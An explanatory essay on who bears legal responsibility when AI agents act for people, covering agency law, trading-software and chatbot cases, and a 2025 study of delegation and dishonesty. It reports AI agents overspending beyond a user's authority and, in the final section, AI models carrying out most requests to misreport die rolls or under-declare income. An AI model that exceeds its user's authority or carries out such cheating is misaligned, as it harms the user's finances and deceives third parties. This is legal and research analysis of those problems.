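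A proxy has *actual authority* to do what the principal has asked and whatever the proxy reasonably believes the request includes. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The boss gave no price limit and said it was urgent, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive service. A boss who gives wide discretion is bound by any reasonable use of it, even one the boss regrets.

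The traveller did set a price limit, which counts heavily against the train. A human assistant who knew that the traveller was due in court might still reasonably believe that arriving mattered more. The legal test is whether the proxy actually believed this and whether the belief was reasonable. With an AI agent, a court might have to skip the first question and ask only what a reasonable person with the same information would have believed.

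*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal has led other people to believe. Suppose an employer tells a railway that an assistant handles all the firm's bookings, but privately tells the assistant to spend no more than 400 euros. If the assistant buys a 460-euro ticket, the employer has to pay, because the railway couldn't have known about the limit. The employer may have a claim against the assistant. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this idea to customer service, where a chatbot's instructions may allow less than the business has led customers to expect.

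Principals are bound by their proxies' bargains because they could otherwise keep the good ones and disown the bad ones. Desai and Riedl point out that nobody could then rely on a proxy, so proxies would be of little use to their principals either.

The law on human proxies fits software badly, partly because software can't consent to represent anyone. The law also relies on proxies wanting to avoid the consequences of exceeding their authority. For a human these can include lost pay, damages or having to honour the deal personally, but an AI agent has no wages to lose. If a human proxy hides the fact that they are buying for someone else, the seller can hold the proxy to the contract. An AI agent that buys a train ticket by logging in with the traveller's own details hides its own involvement instead, and the railway would gain nothing by suing it.

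Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Some may be easier to solve for software than for people. An employer can't make every shop check an assistant's spending limit, but an AI agent often has to send its requests through an API (an interface between programs), and the API can reject them. A railway could build an API that blocks an AI agent from buying non-refundable tickets without proof that its user allows them. This would prevent many disputes, although somebody would still have to pay when the check failed.

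Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the company behind the software, rather than the code, can hold authority and exceed it. That would meet many of agency law's requirements, since a company can consent and has money to lose. However, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that users control these companies directly enough for existing agency law to apply.

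### Two trading programs

Judges have already ruled on contracts that no human decided to make. In 2017 a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange called Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that collected prices from elsewhere. This left the exchange with few orders. Its software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

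That price came from the trading program of another company, B2C2, which was offering ether at 10 bitcoins each, about 250 times the usual rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins in 13 trades for ether worth roughly 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of its program, had deliberately included the strange price as a fallback so that the program could keep running if the exchange had too few orders.

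In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the trades were void because its customers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning, so the majority considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program and anything he learned before the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They found that he wasn't trying to, and B2C2 won on this point. The majority also thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

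Like Matthias in his argument, the judges had to decide how much a programmer needs to foresee. They wrote that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so it would have been enough for Boonen to anticipate that type of mistake without the details.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's own email the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", made the answer clear. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and didn't think people who use them had agreed to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

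The majority could look to the programmer's knowledge because B2C2's program was deterministic: it always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so its actions reflected Boonen's choices. With an AI agent, it is much less clear whose knowledge should count. Suppose a railway accidentally prices a 460-euro ticket at 4.60 euros, and the traveller's AI agent buys it at once. No programmer wrote a rule about suspicious prices, and the traveller is offline. If only human knowledge counts, nobody knew about the mistake, even if the AI agent described the price in its notes as an obvious error. Lord Mance's test would handle this case better, because any reasonable buyer would have noticed the mistake. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own".

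### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for information its chatbot gave a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference in fare.

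In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, like any other page, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

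The decision is a weaker precedent for AI agents than it may look. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its system thoroughly might have a defence. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need to consider software that makes its own choices. Moffatt was also a customer misled by a company's system, whereas the student's own AI agent spent the student's money.

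A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, which is the argument behind the responsibility gap.

### AI agents that shop

A more recent American case concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. In March 2026, Amazon obtained a court order against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that an appeals court lifted the order on 4 August because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Two weeks later, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case,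 according to FindLaw.

The appeals court in effect treated the assistant as an extension of the user, like an ordinary browser. The lower court had treated Perplexity more like a separate party that needed the site owner's permission as well as the user's. Wu explains that the appeals court's view depended on where the software ran. The assistant worked through a browser on the user's computer, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions. The judges left open what would happen if a company had more control, and many AI agents now run on their makers' servers.

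It would be odd if moving the same software from a laptop to a data centre changed who had done the shopping. Wu would ask instead whose task the AI agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the agent should normally have the user's permission to enter the site, unless the company was using the visit for its own purposes. This is a better test of who entered the website, but it doesn't settle the student's complaint, because the agent was carrying out the student's task when it overspent.

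The ruling also doesn't decide who has to pay for a purchase. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviews the terms. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* distinguishes a user's permission to buy something from their assent to particular terms. The student might therefore accept that the AI agent was allowed to buy a ticket, but deny having agreed to a nonrefundable one.

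### Vague instructions and cheating

Nobody in the examples so far wanted the AI agent to do anything wrong. But a principal may prefer a vague instruction because it lets them profit from misconduct without asking for it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the type of instruction affects how much people cheat.

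Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
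|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose what it should report for each number | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of honest or dishonest reports | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The people who set the dial never had to tell the machine to lie. Some may have chosen a setting near the middle without thinking of it as cheating, but the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

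Most of these participants could not easily claim that a responsibility gap protects them. A separate group predicted what the machine would do after training on each set of examples, and the most common predictions were correct. People who picked the dishonest examples could therefore foresee the dishonest reports, even though the machine produced them.

The experiments don't show that people sought out vague instructions to avoid blame. In the second study, about half of the participants delegated, whether they had to write rules or could just set a goal. If they had wanted an excuse, more of them should have delegated when they could just set a goal. Participants' answers about their moral emotions also showed no clear pattern.

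People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions were less alarming. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, much as in the group that set rules. There was no clear difference between instructions for humans and for machines. In a similar study about declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare slightly less income than humans (82.9% compared with 85.0%). Typing an instruction may make people spell out what they want, but an instruction like "get me the best deal you can" leaves nearly as much unstated as the dial does.

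Humans and machines differed much more in whether they obeyed. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they were paid to comply. The four AI models carried out about 60% in the tax study and 95% in the die-roll study. They included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the user's instructions. Someone can write such a ban only if they anticipate that kind of cheating.

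A principal who wants something dishonest done faces one less obstacle with a machine, since a human assistant might refuse. But the principal may also lose some deniability. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and a company's records could show exactly which setting somebody chose.
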